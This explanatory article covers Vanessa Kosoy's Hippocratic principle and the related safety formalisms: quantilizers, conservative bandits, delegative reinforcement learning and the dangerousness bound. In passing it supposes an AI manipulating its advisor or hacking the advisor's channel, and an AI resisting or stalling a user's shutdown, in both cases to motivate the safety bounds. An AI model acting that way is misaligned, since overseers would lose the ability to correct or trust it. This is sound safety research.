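# The Hippocratic principle in AI safety: an AI should not make catastrophe more likely than it would be if the human acted alone

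## What the principle asks, and the ideas needed to understand it

The Hippocratic principle is a proposed requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on a person's behalf. It requires that the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, be no worse than if the user had acted alone. For catastrophes, this means that the AI may raise their probability by at most a small margin over what it would be if the user acted alone. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), proposed the principle in March 2021, along with a formal definition and a sketch of a protocol that would satisfy it. Steve Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, calls this style of research "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers first write down a precise requirement that would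 make an AI safe and then look for algorithms that provably meet it. Many other alignment researchers, including Byrnes, start with an algorithm that looks likely to become powerful and ask how to make it safe.

Kosoy's principle constrains how a machine behaves towards its user. Its name borrows the physician's maxim "first, do no harm", but the principle takes little else from medicine. It is not an oath for AI researchers, such as the one that Siafakas (2021), in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, would have computer science students swear at graduation, or the medical-style licensing of engineers that Sharma (2025) recommends in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. It is also not a rule of medical ethics, where the maxim raises its own technical disputes. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) rejects simply equating "harm" in the maxim with leaving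 a patient worse off than another treatment would have, and *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that minimising harm of that kind can produce a circular ranking of three treatments.

### An engineer, an assistant and one keyboard

An engineer might run a power plant from a single keyboard that an AI assistant can also use. At each moment one of the two types the next command, and either can type anything the other can. Byrnes stresses that they have the same options because this makes their choices directly comparable. By contrast, a person and a robot cooking soup side by side have different arms and move at the same time, so it is far from obvious which of the robot's movements correspond to which of the person's.

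A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, after any history of observations and actions. The engineer has one, whether or not she could write it down. When the pressure climbs, she turns down the burners with probability 19/20 and otherwise waits a minute to see what happens. Late in a long shift, she waits more often. Her policy includes these lapses as well as her skill. The assistant has a policy too, and because a policy responds to the whole history, it already includes any learning the assistant does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one fixed policy can behave one way on histories of under a hundred steps and quite differently on longer ones.

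At the start the assistant does not know what the commands do or what the engineer wants. A *universe* is one complete hypothesis about how the plant responds to each command, how the engineer behaves and what she values. Universes can differ over which of two keys feeds water to the boiler and which drains it, or over whether the engineer would black out the town to avoid running the boiler hot, or would accept some wear to keep the lights on. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the assistant gives to the possible universes before it learns anything. As observations come in, it shifts probability towards the universes that predicted them. This works well if the true universe was among the candidates from the beginning, a condition researchers call realizability. Byrnes notes that this condition cannot strictly hold in a complex world, because a full description of the world would have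 to include the computer that stores the description.

*Value* is a number for how well things turn out. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the value of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the Hippocratic principle, value is measured from the user's point of view. Suppose the engineer scores a year of steady power at 0.9, a year with a week's outage at 0.8 and a burst boiler at 0. A policy that delivers steady power in nine years out of ten and bursts the boiler in the tenth has a value of 0.81, slightly better than a policy that has a week's outage every year but never bursts the boiler. If the engineer finds that ranking absurd, she has given the wrong scores. If a burst boiler is as bad as she thinks, the two years without one should score close together,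 near the top of the scale.

### Catastrophes and traps

A *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad and irreversible that no later success makes up for it, such as the burst boiler at the plant. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A catastrophe need not be global. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply the word to serious medical errors as well as to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

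A *trap* is an action or state after which no course of action leads back to good outcomes, so the learner cannot learn to avoid it in time by trial and error. Traps and catastrophes usually go together, but the catastrophe can come later. For example, if letting salt water into a boiler on Monday dooms it to burst on Thursday, the learner falls into the trap on Monday, perhaps without setting off any alarm, and the catastrophe happens three days later.

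Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defined a trap precisely using regret, the value a learner loses compared with a reference policy, here the best policy for its environment. A learner that makes only recoverable mistakes can reduce its average daily loss towards zero. In a trap, the daily loss never shrinks, so total regret grows in proportion to time for as long as the plant was meant to run.

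### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy's smallest example has two states and two actions. In the plant version, the water level has fallen and somebody must press one of two keys, because otherwise the boiler will run dry. One key feeds the boiler, and the plant earns a point for every hour it runs. The other drains the boiler, which then bursts, and the plant earns nothing from then on, whichever key is pressed afterward. In a second universe, the keys' functions are swapped.

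A learner with no further information must still press a key. If it presses the left key with a probability of 70 percent, it destroys the plant 70 percent of the time in the universe where the left key is fatal and 30 percent of the time in the other. These two risks add up to 100 percent whatever algorithm the learner uses, so in at least one universe it destroys the plant at least half the time. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, and the learner can neither neglect it nor risk it.

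Real keyboards have more keys, which only delays the accident. In a common method, the learner usually types the best command it has found so far, but one time in a hundred it types a random command in case that works better. If the keyboard offers a hundred commands, one of them fatal, and the assistant types once a minute, it will take ten thousand minutes on average, or just under a week, to type the fatal one. Kosoy observes that algorithms that explore randomly like this, given enough time, enter every trap they come across.

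Exploring less and less over time does not remove the difficulty either. Cohen and colleagues studied agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible from their current situation, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, however rarely. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it eventually will. With probability one, then, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has no further opportunity to destroy itself (an assistant permanently locked out of the keyboard, for example). The proof assumes that the environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever, and that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The second assumption is the one to relax, because an assistant with some reason to think a key is fatal does not need to test it.

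Most proofs that learning algorithms perform well assume away the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that every state stays reachable from every other, so the learner can recover from any mistake. Others assume that the learner returns to its starting position after each episode, as in a video game. There are also proofs that evaluate the learner only on what it does from its present position, regardless of how it got there. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by that standard, because every action there is equally bad and so none is a wrong choice.

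Training in a simulator is a more serious answer, since an assistant could burst simulated boilers without hurting anyone. It protects against the dangers the simulator's programmers thought to include. Kosoy ruled it out for tasks where the simulation misses intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, argue that a sufficiently general agent will sooner or later meet situations its training never covered.

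They also note that feedback in the real world is limited, because one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. If a command bursts the boiler one time in a thousand, there is a 60 percent chance that five hundred uses will pass without incident, leaving no accidents in the assistant's log.

### What the engineer's behaviour tells the learner

The engineer has run the plant for years without destroying the boiler. Suppose that she presses the correct key 999 times in 1,000, and that the assistant starts out considering the two universes equally likely. When it sees her press the left key, the odds that the left key feeds the boiler become 999 to 1, because in the other universe she would press that key only once in 1,000 times. If her slips are independent, seeing her press it again raises the odds to about a million to one. The assistant has learned which key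 is fatal by watching her, without anyone pressing that key.

To make this inference, the assistant needs hypotheses that link the engineer's conduct to the workings of the plant, so a universe includes a description of the user as well as the machinery. Kosoy's 2019 theorem already paired each hypothesis about the environment with one about the advisor, the human to whom the learner can hand over a decision. Her argument for involving a human was that no algorithm can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that anyone who can accomplish a task already has the knowledge needed for it. Much of that knowledge is complicated and partly intuitive, which makes it hard to write down as a formal specification, but a procedure that keeps the person involved can draw on knowledge they could never put into words.

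How much the assistant learns from watching the engineer depends on how competent she is. If she had no idea which key was which, she would press keys at random in both universes, and watching her would not change the odds. Her omissions are also harder to interpret than her actions. If she never types a certain command, it may be lethal, or it may be an excellent idea that has never occurred to her, and the assistant cannot tell which from her behaviour alone. A learner that avoids everything she would not do therefore gives up excellent commands in order to avoid lethal ones.

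### The human baseline

The 2019 theorem assumed an advisor who never enters a trap. Few engineers could guarantee that, and the Hippocratic principle does not require it of them. The *human baseline* is the probability of each outcome if the user kept acting alone under her own policy, including the chance that she bursts the boiler herself.

Byrnes illustrates the point with Russian roulette: if the human plays a round and survives, the AI should not feel free to sign her up for round after round. Similarly, suppose that once a year, when short of time, the engineer at the plant overrides a safety cut-out, which carries a 1 percent chance of bursting the boiler. The assistant sees her do this without an accident. If it concluded that the override was safe and used it every day, it would have about a 97 percent chance of bursting the boiler within a year, even though it typed only commands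 that she types herself. Copying her actions therefore protects the plant only if the assistant also takes the dangerous ones as rarely as she does.

Suppose the engineer's total risk of catastrophe when working alone is 1 percent a year, and the permitted margin is 0.1 percentage points. The assistant may then run a risk of at most 1.1 percent. If it worked with a careless colleague whose own risk is 5 percent, it could go up to 5.1 percent. The principle is therefore a *relative limit*, a cap on how far the AI may raise the probability of catastrophe above the human baseline. An *absolute limit* would hold the assistant to the same figure whoever it worked with. Once the assistant takes over the work, nobody can observe the baseline, because the engineer never works that year alone. The assistant has to estimate it from what it has learned about her and the plant.

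## 2015 to 2020: staying close to a trusted policy and handing back dangerous choices

Reinforcement learning researchers were comparing learners with a baseline policy several years before Kosoy stated her principle. They mostly had businesses in mind. A company has a procedure that works tolerably well and suspects a better one exists, but it will let an algorithm look for it only if the search cannot cost too much.

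### Improving on a policy without falling below it

Work on *safe policy improvement* begins with a log of what an existing policy did and the reward it received. In 2015 Philip Thomas and his co-authors used such logs to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Their method reweights the logged results, so if the new policy would have typed some sequence of commands twice as often as the old one did, the reward from that sequence counts twice. It then calculates a lower bound on the new policy's true performance that holds with, say, 95 percent confidence. The new policy goes into service only if that bound is high enough, for example higher than the old policy's performance. The method has trouble with commands that the old policy never typed, because the log contains no examples of them to reweight.

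Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, worked from a model of the environment instead. They assumed that the model is inaccurate but that its user knows how inaccurate it might be, which leaves a range of candidate models. For each candidate, they subtracted the baseline policy's reward from the new policy's, and they looked for the policy whose worst difference was highest. Copying the baseline always gives a difference of zero, so the best policy does at least as well as the baseline in every candidate model.

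Subtracting inside each model cancels the uncertainty that the two policies share. Suppose the model of the power plant is accurate by day, but at night the engineer's usual routine might produce anything from 40 to 60 units. By day her routine produces 50 units, and a new one would produce 55. A policy that uses the new routine by day and hers at night is five units better in every candidate model, because the night output in each model is the same for both policies. Comparing the extremes would give no reason to switch, since the new policy might produce as little as 95 units in total and hers as much as 110. A learner can therefore improve on the baseline where its model is good and fall back on the baseline where it is poor.

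Petrik and colleagues showed that finding the best such policy exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They proposed an approximate algorithm that did significantly better than standard approaches in several test domains. The method also requires a known baseline policy. An engineer's habits are rarely written down, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the learner has to estimate them.

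### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies how a learner can do nearly as well as a baseline while trying out actions for real, rather than evaluating them from old logs. In a *bandit* problem, the learner picks one of several actions in each round and sees only that action's reward. Nothing carries over to the next round except what it has learned. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford for its revenue to be more than 10 percent below normal at any time.

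They wrote the company's condition as a constraint on the learner's total reward:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) · t · r₀, for every round t

Here r₀ is the expected reward of the default action (the old website), r₁ to rₜ are the expected rewards of the actions the learner chose in rounds 1 to t, and α is the fraction of the default income the company is willing to lose, in this case 0.1. The constraint has to hold at every round, so the learner cannot lose heavily in the first month and make up the loss later.

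Wu and colleagues call the left side minus the right side the *budget*. Each round of the default action adds α · r₀ to the budget, which is 0.05 if the old website earns 0.5 per round. An untried design might earn nothing while the right side still grows by 0.45, so trying it for one round could reduce the budget by 0.45. The learner therefore has to play the default nine times before it can play one round with a design it knows nothing about.

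Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this calculation every round. It first runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, which suggests the action with the highest reward still consistent with the evidence. It then works out the lowest plausible value of the budget after that action. If that value is zero or more, it takes the suggested action; otherwise it plays the default. As the learner gathers evidence that a new design is good, its pessimistic estimate for that design rises and it needs the default less often. The constraint holds as long as the learner's confidence intervals are correct, and the company can choose the probability that they are.

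A simpler plan is to play the default long enough to build up a large budget, then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues found that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor on the order of 1/(α · r₀), which is 20 with the numbers above. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret. Wu and colleagues also proved that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable, even for a learner that has to satisfy the constraint only at the end.

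*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the constraint to cases where a company's existing strategy may choose a different action in each round. Extending it to full reinforcement learning, where actions have delayed effects, was harder. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in this setting the baseline policy may not add to the budget straight away. For example, an engineer who takes over an overheated plant might earn nothing in the first few hours while she cools it down. A policy's long-run average also doesn't reliably predict how much it will have earned by a particular hour, so a learner that satisfies the constraint on average may still do badly along the way.

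Even a learner that satisfied the constraint exactly could destroy the plant. Suppose the plant earns one point for every hour it runs, the assistant's contract lasts 1,000 hours and α is 0.1. The assistant could run the plant perfectly for 900 hours and then burst the boiler. It would earn nothing more, but at hour 1,000 it would still have 900 points, the 90 percent that the constraint requires, and it would have been above the required total at every earlier hour. If the constraint applies to expected reward, the assistant could instead take a 10 percent chance of bursting the boiler in the first hour.

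This cannot happen in a bandit problem, because a bad choice loses only one round's reward and does not affect the next round. In the plant, scoring a burst boiler at minus a million points would stop the assistant from bursting it by experimenting, but would also stop it from learning any new command. The assistant would have to assume that any untried command could lose a million points, and at a tenth of a point per hour, it would need more than a thousand years to accumulate enough for a single trial. A total reward combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, so protection against catastrophe needs some way of controlling the probability itself.

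### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor found a way to do this without knowing which actions are dangerous. She was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, and presented the idea at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that maximises its winnings on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash. Its instructions leave out something its operators care about. The harder it searches for high-scoring plans, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of the omission.

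A quantilizer searches less hard than a system that always takes the best-scoring action. It chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a trusted policy might do, a method called *quantilization*. It starts with a *base distribution*, which says how likely the trusted policy would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by how well they score on its instructions and, starting from the top, keeps actions until together they make up a fraction φ of the base distribution's probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution. If the trusted policy is a person, the base distribution can be a collection of recordings of people doing the task, and with φ = 0.1 the quantilizer imitates a random recording from the best-scoring tenth. With φ = 1 it imitates the trusted policy.

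The safety guarantee follows from a short calculation. Write P(a) for the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The kept actions had a total probability of φ under the base distribution, and they must have a total probability of 1 under the quantilizer, so the quantilizer takes each of them 1/φ times as often as the trusted policy would. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of it counts.) It never takes the other actions. So for every action, without exception,

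Q(a) ≤ P(a)/φ

Now take any bad event E, and let p(E | a) be the chance that action a leads to it. To get the quantilizer's total chance of causing E, one adds up Q(a) · p(E | a) over all the actions. Each term is at most 1/φ times the matching term for the trusted policy, so the sum is too:

probability of E under the quantilizer ≤ (1/φ) × probability of E under the trusted policy

The calculation uses the fact that an action has the same consequences whoever takes it, as a command typed on the shared keyboard does.

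For example, suppose the engineer has 1,000 equally likely plans for restarting the plant, and exactly one of them bursts the boiler. On her own, she has a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. With φ = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans that score best. In the worst case, the fatal plan is among them, perhaps because it is the fastest way to restart. The quantilizer then has a 1 percent chance of picking it, ten times the engineer's risk. An AI that always took the best-scoring plan would be certain to pick the fatal one if it scored highest. But a quantilizer with φ = 0.001 would also keep only the top plan, and the bound on the chance of disaster would then rise to 100 percent and guarantee nothing.

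Taylor's method is also optimal under the cap. If an agent may take no action more than ten times as often as the trusted policy does, it does best by taking the highest-scoring actions as often as the cap allows, which is what the quantilizer with φ = 0.1 does. How useful this is depends on the trusted policy. A quantilizer with φ = 0.1 performs roughly as well as choosing the highest-scoring of ten independent plans from the engineer. If only one in a million of her plans would solve the problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs a φ of about one in a million, and may then multiply her risk of catastrophe by up to a million. The method suits tasks that a human could occasionally do by luck, provided that human disasters are much rarer than those lucky successes.

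The same argument limits the expected harm from the quantilizer's actions to 1/φ times the expected harm from the trusted policy's, but only if no action does net good, which would count as negative harm. Suppose that half of a person's ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unforeseen good in the long run and the other half do 1,000 units of unforeseen harm. The expected harm from imitating her is zero, so the limit is also zero. But a quantilizer that happened to select only from the harmful half would have an expected harm of 1,000. An AI that acts widely in the world could plausibly have large side effects in both directions. The bound on the chance of a catastrophe still holds, because probabilities are never negative.

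Taylor's bound and the Hippocratic principle both set a limit relative to the trusted policy's own risk, but Taylor's bound multiplies that risk, while the Hippocratic principle adds a margin to it. If the engineer's risk is 1 percent a year, φ = 0.1 allows up to 10 percent, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 1.1 percent. If her risk is one in a million, the multiplier is stricter, allowing one in 100,000, while the margin allows slightly more than one in 1,000.

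The factor of 1/φ applies to a single draw, so the draw needs to cover a whole plan. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* warned that quantilizing again at every step may make the agent optimize much too hard. Kosoy extended Taylor's method to *Markov decision processes*, the standard mathematical model of tasks in which each action affects the agent's next situation. In her version, the agent chooses a whole policy, and an unknown penalty on its rewards represents the unknown harm.

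### Asking an advisor in 2017

A quantilizer uses the trusted policy as given and cannot ask the engineer about a plan that looks suspiciously good. Kosoy's work on *delegation*, in which the AI lets the human choose the next action, gives the AI a way to learn more while it works.

Kosoy published a first version in 2017 as *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what somebody wants from what they do. In this setting, the human, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, knows how the environment works and what they themselves value, but the agent knows neither. At any point the agent can act or delegate, and when it delegates, it sees what the advisor does. Kosoy wanted the advisor's actions to reveal what to aim for and to show the agent a safe way to explore. Without such help, an agent that takes every possible danger seriously may be too cautious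 to do anything useful.

Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that plans far enough ahead will obtain nearly as much value as the best policy would. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, one of which must be true. The environments can be very general, and what happens next may depend on the entire history. The advisor can make mistakes, but must be more likely to choose better actions than worse ones, and serious mistakes must be rare. The advisor's reliability, which Kosoy writes as β, must also grow faster than the two-thirds power of the planning horizon.

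A reader of the essay worked out where the two-thirds comes from. Over a horizon of t rounds, the agent acts for itself only when it expects to lose less than 1/(β · t^(1/3)) by doing so, and otherwise it delegates. Its own choices therefore lose it at most about t^(2/3)/β in total. It also delegates at most about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time through the advisor's imperfections, which adds up to the same amount. Delegating more readily would increase the second loss, and delegating less readily would increase the first. The total loss approaches zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). For a task of a million rounds, t^(2/3) is 10,000, so the agent may consult the advisor thousands of times, and the advisor's average mistake must lose much less than a ten-thousandth of everything at stake.

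Another reader asked how this could be safe, since an advisor who usually picks good actions will sometimes pick a fatal one. Kosoy agreed that the chance is above zero. But falling into a trap is so harmful that an advisor who meets the condition must do it very rarely, and even more rarely on longer tasks.

The essay also deals with *corruption*, which happens when someone, possibly the agent itself, manipulates the advisor or hacks the channel through which the advisor communicates. The advisor's actions then no longer show what the advisor would judge best, and an agent that learns from them could go badly wrong. Kosoy's theorem covers such cases if it is possible to avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much value, and if the advisor is so averse to corruption that it acts as though the agent would do the worst possible thing from the moment corruption occurred. She considered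 this second condition much too strong, because by then the agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and carry on without the advisor.

The assumption that the advisor knows how the environment works is also unrealistic, but Kosoy could not simply drop it. An agent that cannot tell two universes apart beforehand cannot guarantee a good result in both, as the example of the two unlabelled keys shows. In a second result, the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, which the agent assumes are well calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. The agent then converges to the policy that is best according to those beliefs. Kosoy argued that an AI's designer cannot reasonably expect more than this. She used the same standard in her later principle, where she judges outcomes by the user's own beliefs.

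### The delegation theorem of 2019

In the 2019 paper *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy studied a simpler world and proved more about it. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward for each state, so it no longer has to infer what the advisor wants, but it does not know where each action leads. It starts by assigning equal probability to N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor.

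The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls *ε-sane*, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. In every state, an ε-sane advisor never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap. The advisor must also, in every state, have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently long-term planner. An engineer who never touches the drain and picks at random among ten safe burner settings, one of which is the best, is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, even if the other nine settings waste fuel.

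Such an engineer is safe but not good at the job, so an agent that delegated every decision to her would never burst the boiler and would never run the plant well either. The theorem requires the agent to do better. Kosoy's algorithm divides time into intervals of T rounds and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it currently finds each of them.
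2. In each round, it looks up an action that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before taking the action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking this action in this state, the agent takes it. If even one of them implies that the advisor would never do so, the agent delegates.
4. It observes the result, and the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates its probabilities.
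5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check in step 3, and delegates when there are none.

Step 3 uses the advisor's sanity to test whether an action is safe. If the advisor never enters traps, any action the advisor might take is safe. An action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe whichever hypothesis is true. In the example of the two unlabelled keys, one hypothesis is that the left key feeds the boiler and the engineer always presses it, and the other is that the right key feeds the boiler and the engineer always presses that one. Neither key passes the test, so the assistant delegates to the engineer. The engineer presses the left key, which rules out the second hypothesis, and from then on the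 assistant can press the left key itself.

The test fails if the engineer can make mistakes. Suppose that she presses the wrong key once in 1,000 times, and that the assistant's hypotheses describe her accurately. She might then press either key under either hypothesis, so both keys pass the test and the assistant never asks. It picks one of the two hypotheses at random and presses the key that is best under that hypothesis. This has a 50 percent chance of bursting the boiler, 500 times the engineer's own risk. The algorithm checks whether the advisor would ever take an action but ignores how often, which is harmless only if the advisor never makes a fatal mistake.

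Delegation also has to become rare, or the agent would be of little use. Kosoy's proof limits the number of delegations by showing that the agent learns from each one. When the agent delegates in step 3, at least one remaining hypothesis, with a probability of at least η, implies that the advisor will not take the proposed action. The hypothesis that the agent is following also has a probability of at least η, but implies that the advisor takes the action with a probability greater than ε. Whatever the advisor does, the agent therefore learns something about which hypothesis is right, on average by an amount at least proportional to η · ε. The agent's initial uncertainty among N equally likely hypotheses is ln N. Because it cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with, the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(η · ε).

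Discarding hypotheses in step 5 lets the agent stop asking, and it is also the main source of danger. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could force the agent to delegate forever. But the agent might discard the true hypothesis and then regard a fatal action as safe. The chance of this is at most η · (N − 1). With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, it is at most 0.9 percent. A lower threshold reduces the risk but increases the number of questions.

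The theorem measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent discounts a reward that comes n rounds later by γⁿ, so it effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Averaged over the N hypotheses,

regret ≤ C · [ ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ) · T · ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) · T · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A) ]

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a fixed constant whose size Kosoy does not give. The first term covers the risk of discarding the truth. The second comes from changing plans at the end of each interval, which can leave the agent badly placed for the next one. The third is what the agent loses by following wrong hypotheses while it is still learning, and the fourth is the cost of leaving decisions to an advisor who is safe but possibly mediocre.

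Kosoy then chose η to shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T to grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. The limit on regret is then proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The limit on the number of delegations is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with a small probability that the agent exceeds it. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret falls to a tenth and the limit on delegations becomes ten times higher, so the agent asks for help in a far smaller share of its rounds. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for learners that avoid traps through prior knowledge or human help.

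These rates leave out the number of hypotheses, N. The limit on regret also grows as N to the power of 1.5, a factor of about 32,000 for 1,000 hypotheses. Since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway, the limit is uninformative until (1 − γ)^(1/4) is smaller than 1/32,000. Unless C is tiny, this requires a horizon of around 10¹⁸ rounds, or nearly two trillion years at one command a minute. Algorithms often do far better than their worst-case bounds, but nobody could rely on this bound to certify a real assistant.

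Kosoy acknowledged other limits. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The algorithm is also not "anytime", because η and T depend on the discount. An operator has to decide in advance how far ahead the agent should plan, and cannot expect the guarantee to improve just by running the agent for longer. Later theorems by Cohen, Hutter, Plaut and others compare a learner with the record of its mentor, their word for the advisor.

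### The dangerousness bound

When Kosoy stated the Hippocratic principle in March 2021, she named an earlier proposal of her own, the *dangerousness bound*, as similar. She had proposed it because she worried about guarantees like those above, which depend on realizability. If the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model accurately, the AI is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible by those beliefs. Kosoy was particularly concerned about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not yet capable enough to know that it should not. She chose a second requirement meant to hold even in that case, which was that running the AI should not make things worse than not running it.

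To make this precise, she imagined some event S that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better assistant. One policy follows the baseline until S happens, then switches to whatever is best according to the user's beliefs. Another follows the AI until S, then makes the same switch. The AI's *S-dangerousness* is the expected value of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or below, the AI does no harm by this measure. If the plant has an expected value of 0.90 when the engineer runs it until the better assistant arrives, and 0.85 when the current assistant runs it until then, the current assistant's S-dangerousness is 0.05.

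Both policies switch at S because an AI can do well in the short term by using up what will be needed later. An assistant might outperform the engineer for a year by running the boiler at full heat every day, but ruin the boiler in the process. Comparing only that year's output would favour the assistant. The dangerousness bound also counts the loss of the great deal that a better assistant could have done with a sound boiler. Kosoy wanted the bound to hold for every choice of S, so that the AI could not gamble on when it would be replaced.

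She applied it to a user who tries to shut the AI down, in a case where the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown. An AI that prevented the shutdown by doing something irreversible to the user would be highly dangerous by this measure, because it would permanently destroy value. Stalling for a long time would also count against the AI, even if it damaged nothing, because value is lost in the meantime. An AI with low dangerousness could at most resist briefly, without damaging anything, and then give in.

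Such a bound would be useful even for AI systems that nobody fully understands. An untrusted program could propose actions, each with a formal proof that the action is safe enough, and a simple checker could reject any action whose proof fails. The people running the system would need to trust the checker but not the program.

Kosoy was unsure whether an AI could satisfy the bound and still be useful. In favour, she argued that an AI can test how well it understands its user, without assuming much about them, by predicting their answers to questions drawn at random from a fixed collection and checking whether it was right. It then takes only the actions that this evidence supports, and when there are none it follows the baseline, which is assumed to be fairly safe. But Kosoy saw a difficulty if the AI has to learn the user's views through debate, in which the user hears arguments on both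 sides before answering. The AI could be certain how the user would answer a question and still not know whether a rebuttal they have never heard would change their mind, and no number of tests can establish that no such rebuttal exists.

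## March 2021: the principle stated and defined

On 17 March 2021, Kosoy proposed a simpler comparison than the dangerousness bound and named it the Hippocratic principle. She wrote that "an AI shouldn't make things worse compared to letting the user handle them", where "worse" means worse in expectation according to the user's own beliefs. This is a weaker requirement than in her 2017 and 2019 theorems, where the AI had to come close to the best available policy. Under the new principle it only has to do at least as well as the user would, which Kosoy thought was still enough to make it worth running.

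The setting extends the one in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The user and the AI share the same input and output channels, and the AI decides whether it or the user is in control. In the 2017 formalism, an advisor who receives a decision has to choose an action and cannot pass the decision back. At the power plant, the assistant therefore decides who types each command, and the engineer cannot take control back. Any limit on the assistant has to cover when it hands over control as well as the commands it types itself.

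### The condition

Kosoy's formal version of the principle is a single inequality:

for every T: E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E[V_υ(T)] under πᵘ_υ − E[V_υ(T)] under πᵃ )₊ ] ≤ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- υ (upsilon) is a universe and ζ (zeta) is the AI's prior. E_{υ∼ζ} is an average over all universes in which each universe counts in proportion to its prior probability.
- πᵘ_υ is the user's policy in universe υ. It carries the label υ because universes differ in how the user behaves.
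- πᵃ is the AI's policy. It has no such label, because the AI does not know which universe it is in. It can still behave differently in different universes once its observations differ.
- T is the event at which somebody measures the outcome or ends the experiment. It must happen with probability one whatever anybody does.
- V_υ(T) is the value of the situation after T, from the point of view of the user in universe υ. E[V_υ(T)] is the average of that value over everything that chance might bring in that universe. It depends on how the universe responds to actions, which Kosoy writes as μ_υ.
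-₊ is the positive part. It leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero.
- ε (epsilon) is the permitted margin, a small number.

The left-hand side is the average of the assistant's *shortfall* across all universes, weighted by the prior. In any one universe, such as the one where the left key feeds the boiler, the shortfall is how much better things would be at T, on average, if the engineer typed every command than if the assistant were in charge. If the assistant does better than the engineer, the shortfall is zero.

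None of this requires the assistant itself to reason by updating probabilities. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes reports Kosoy telling him that she makes no strong claims about the inner workings of future powerful algorithms. She uses averages over a prior as a standard for judging them.

### Gains in one universe cannot pay for losses in another

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to a universe in which the plant's boiler is modern and 0.1 to one in which it is old. It considers running the boiler hotter than the engineer would. At some time T, this would leave the plant 0.2 better off than under the engineer if the boiler is modern, and 0.3 worse off if it is old. On average the plan looks good:

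0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15

But the positive part replaces the gain in the first universe with zero before the averaging starts, so the expected shortfall is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

If ε is 0.01, the plan fails. Making the modern boiler more productive would not help, since even a gain ten times as large would leave the expected shortfall at 0.03. The assistant can pass only by losing less in the second universe or by finding evidence about which universe it is in.

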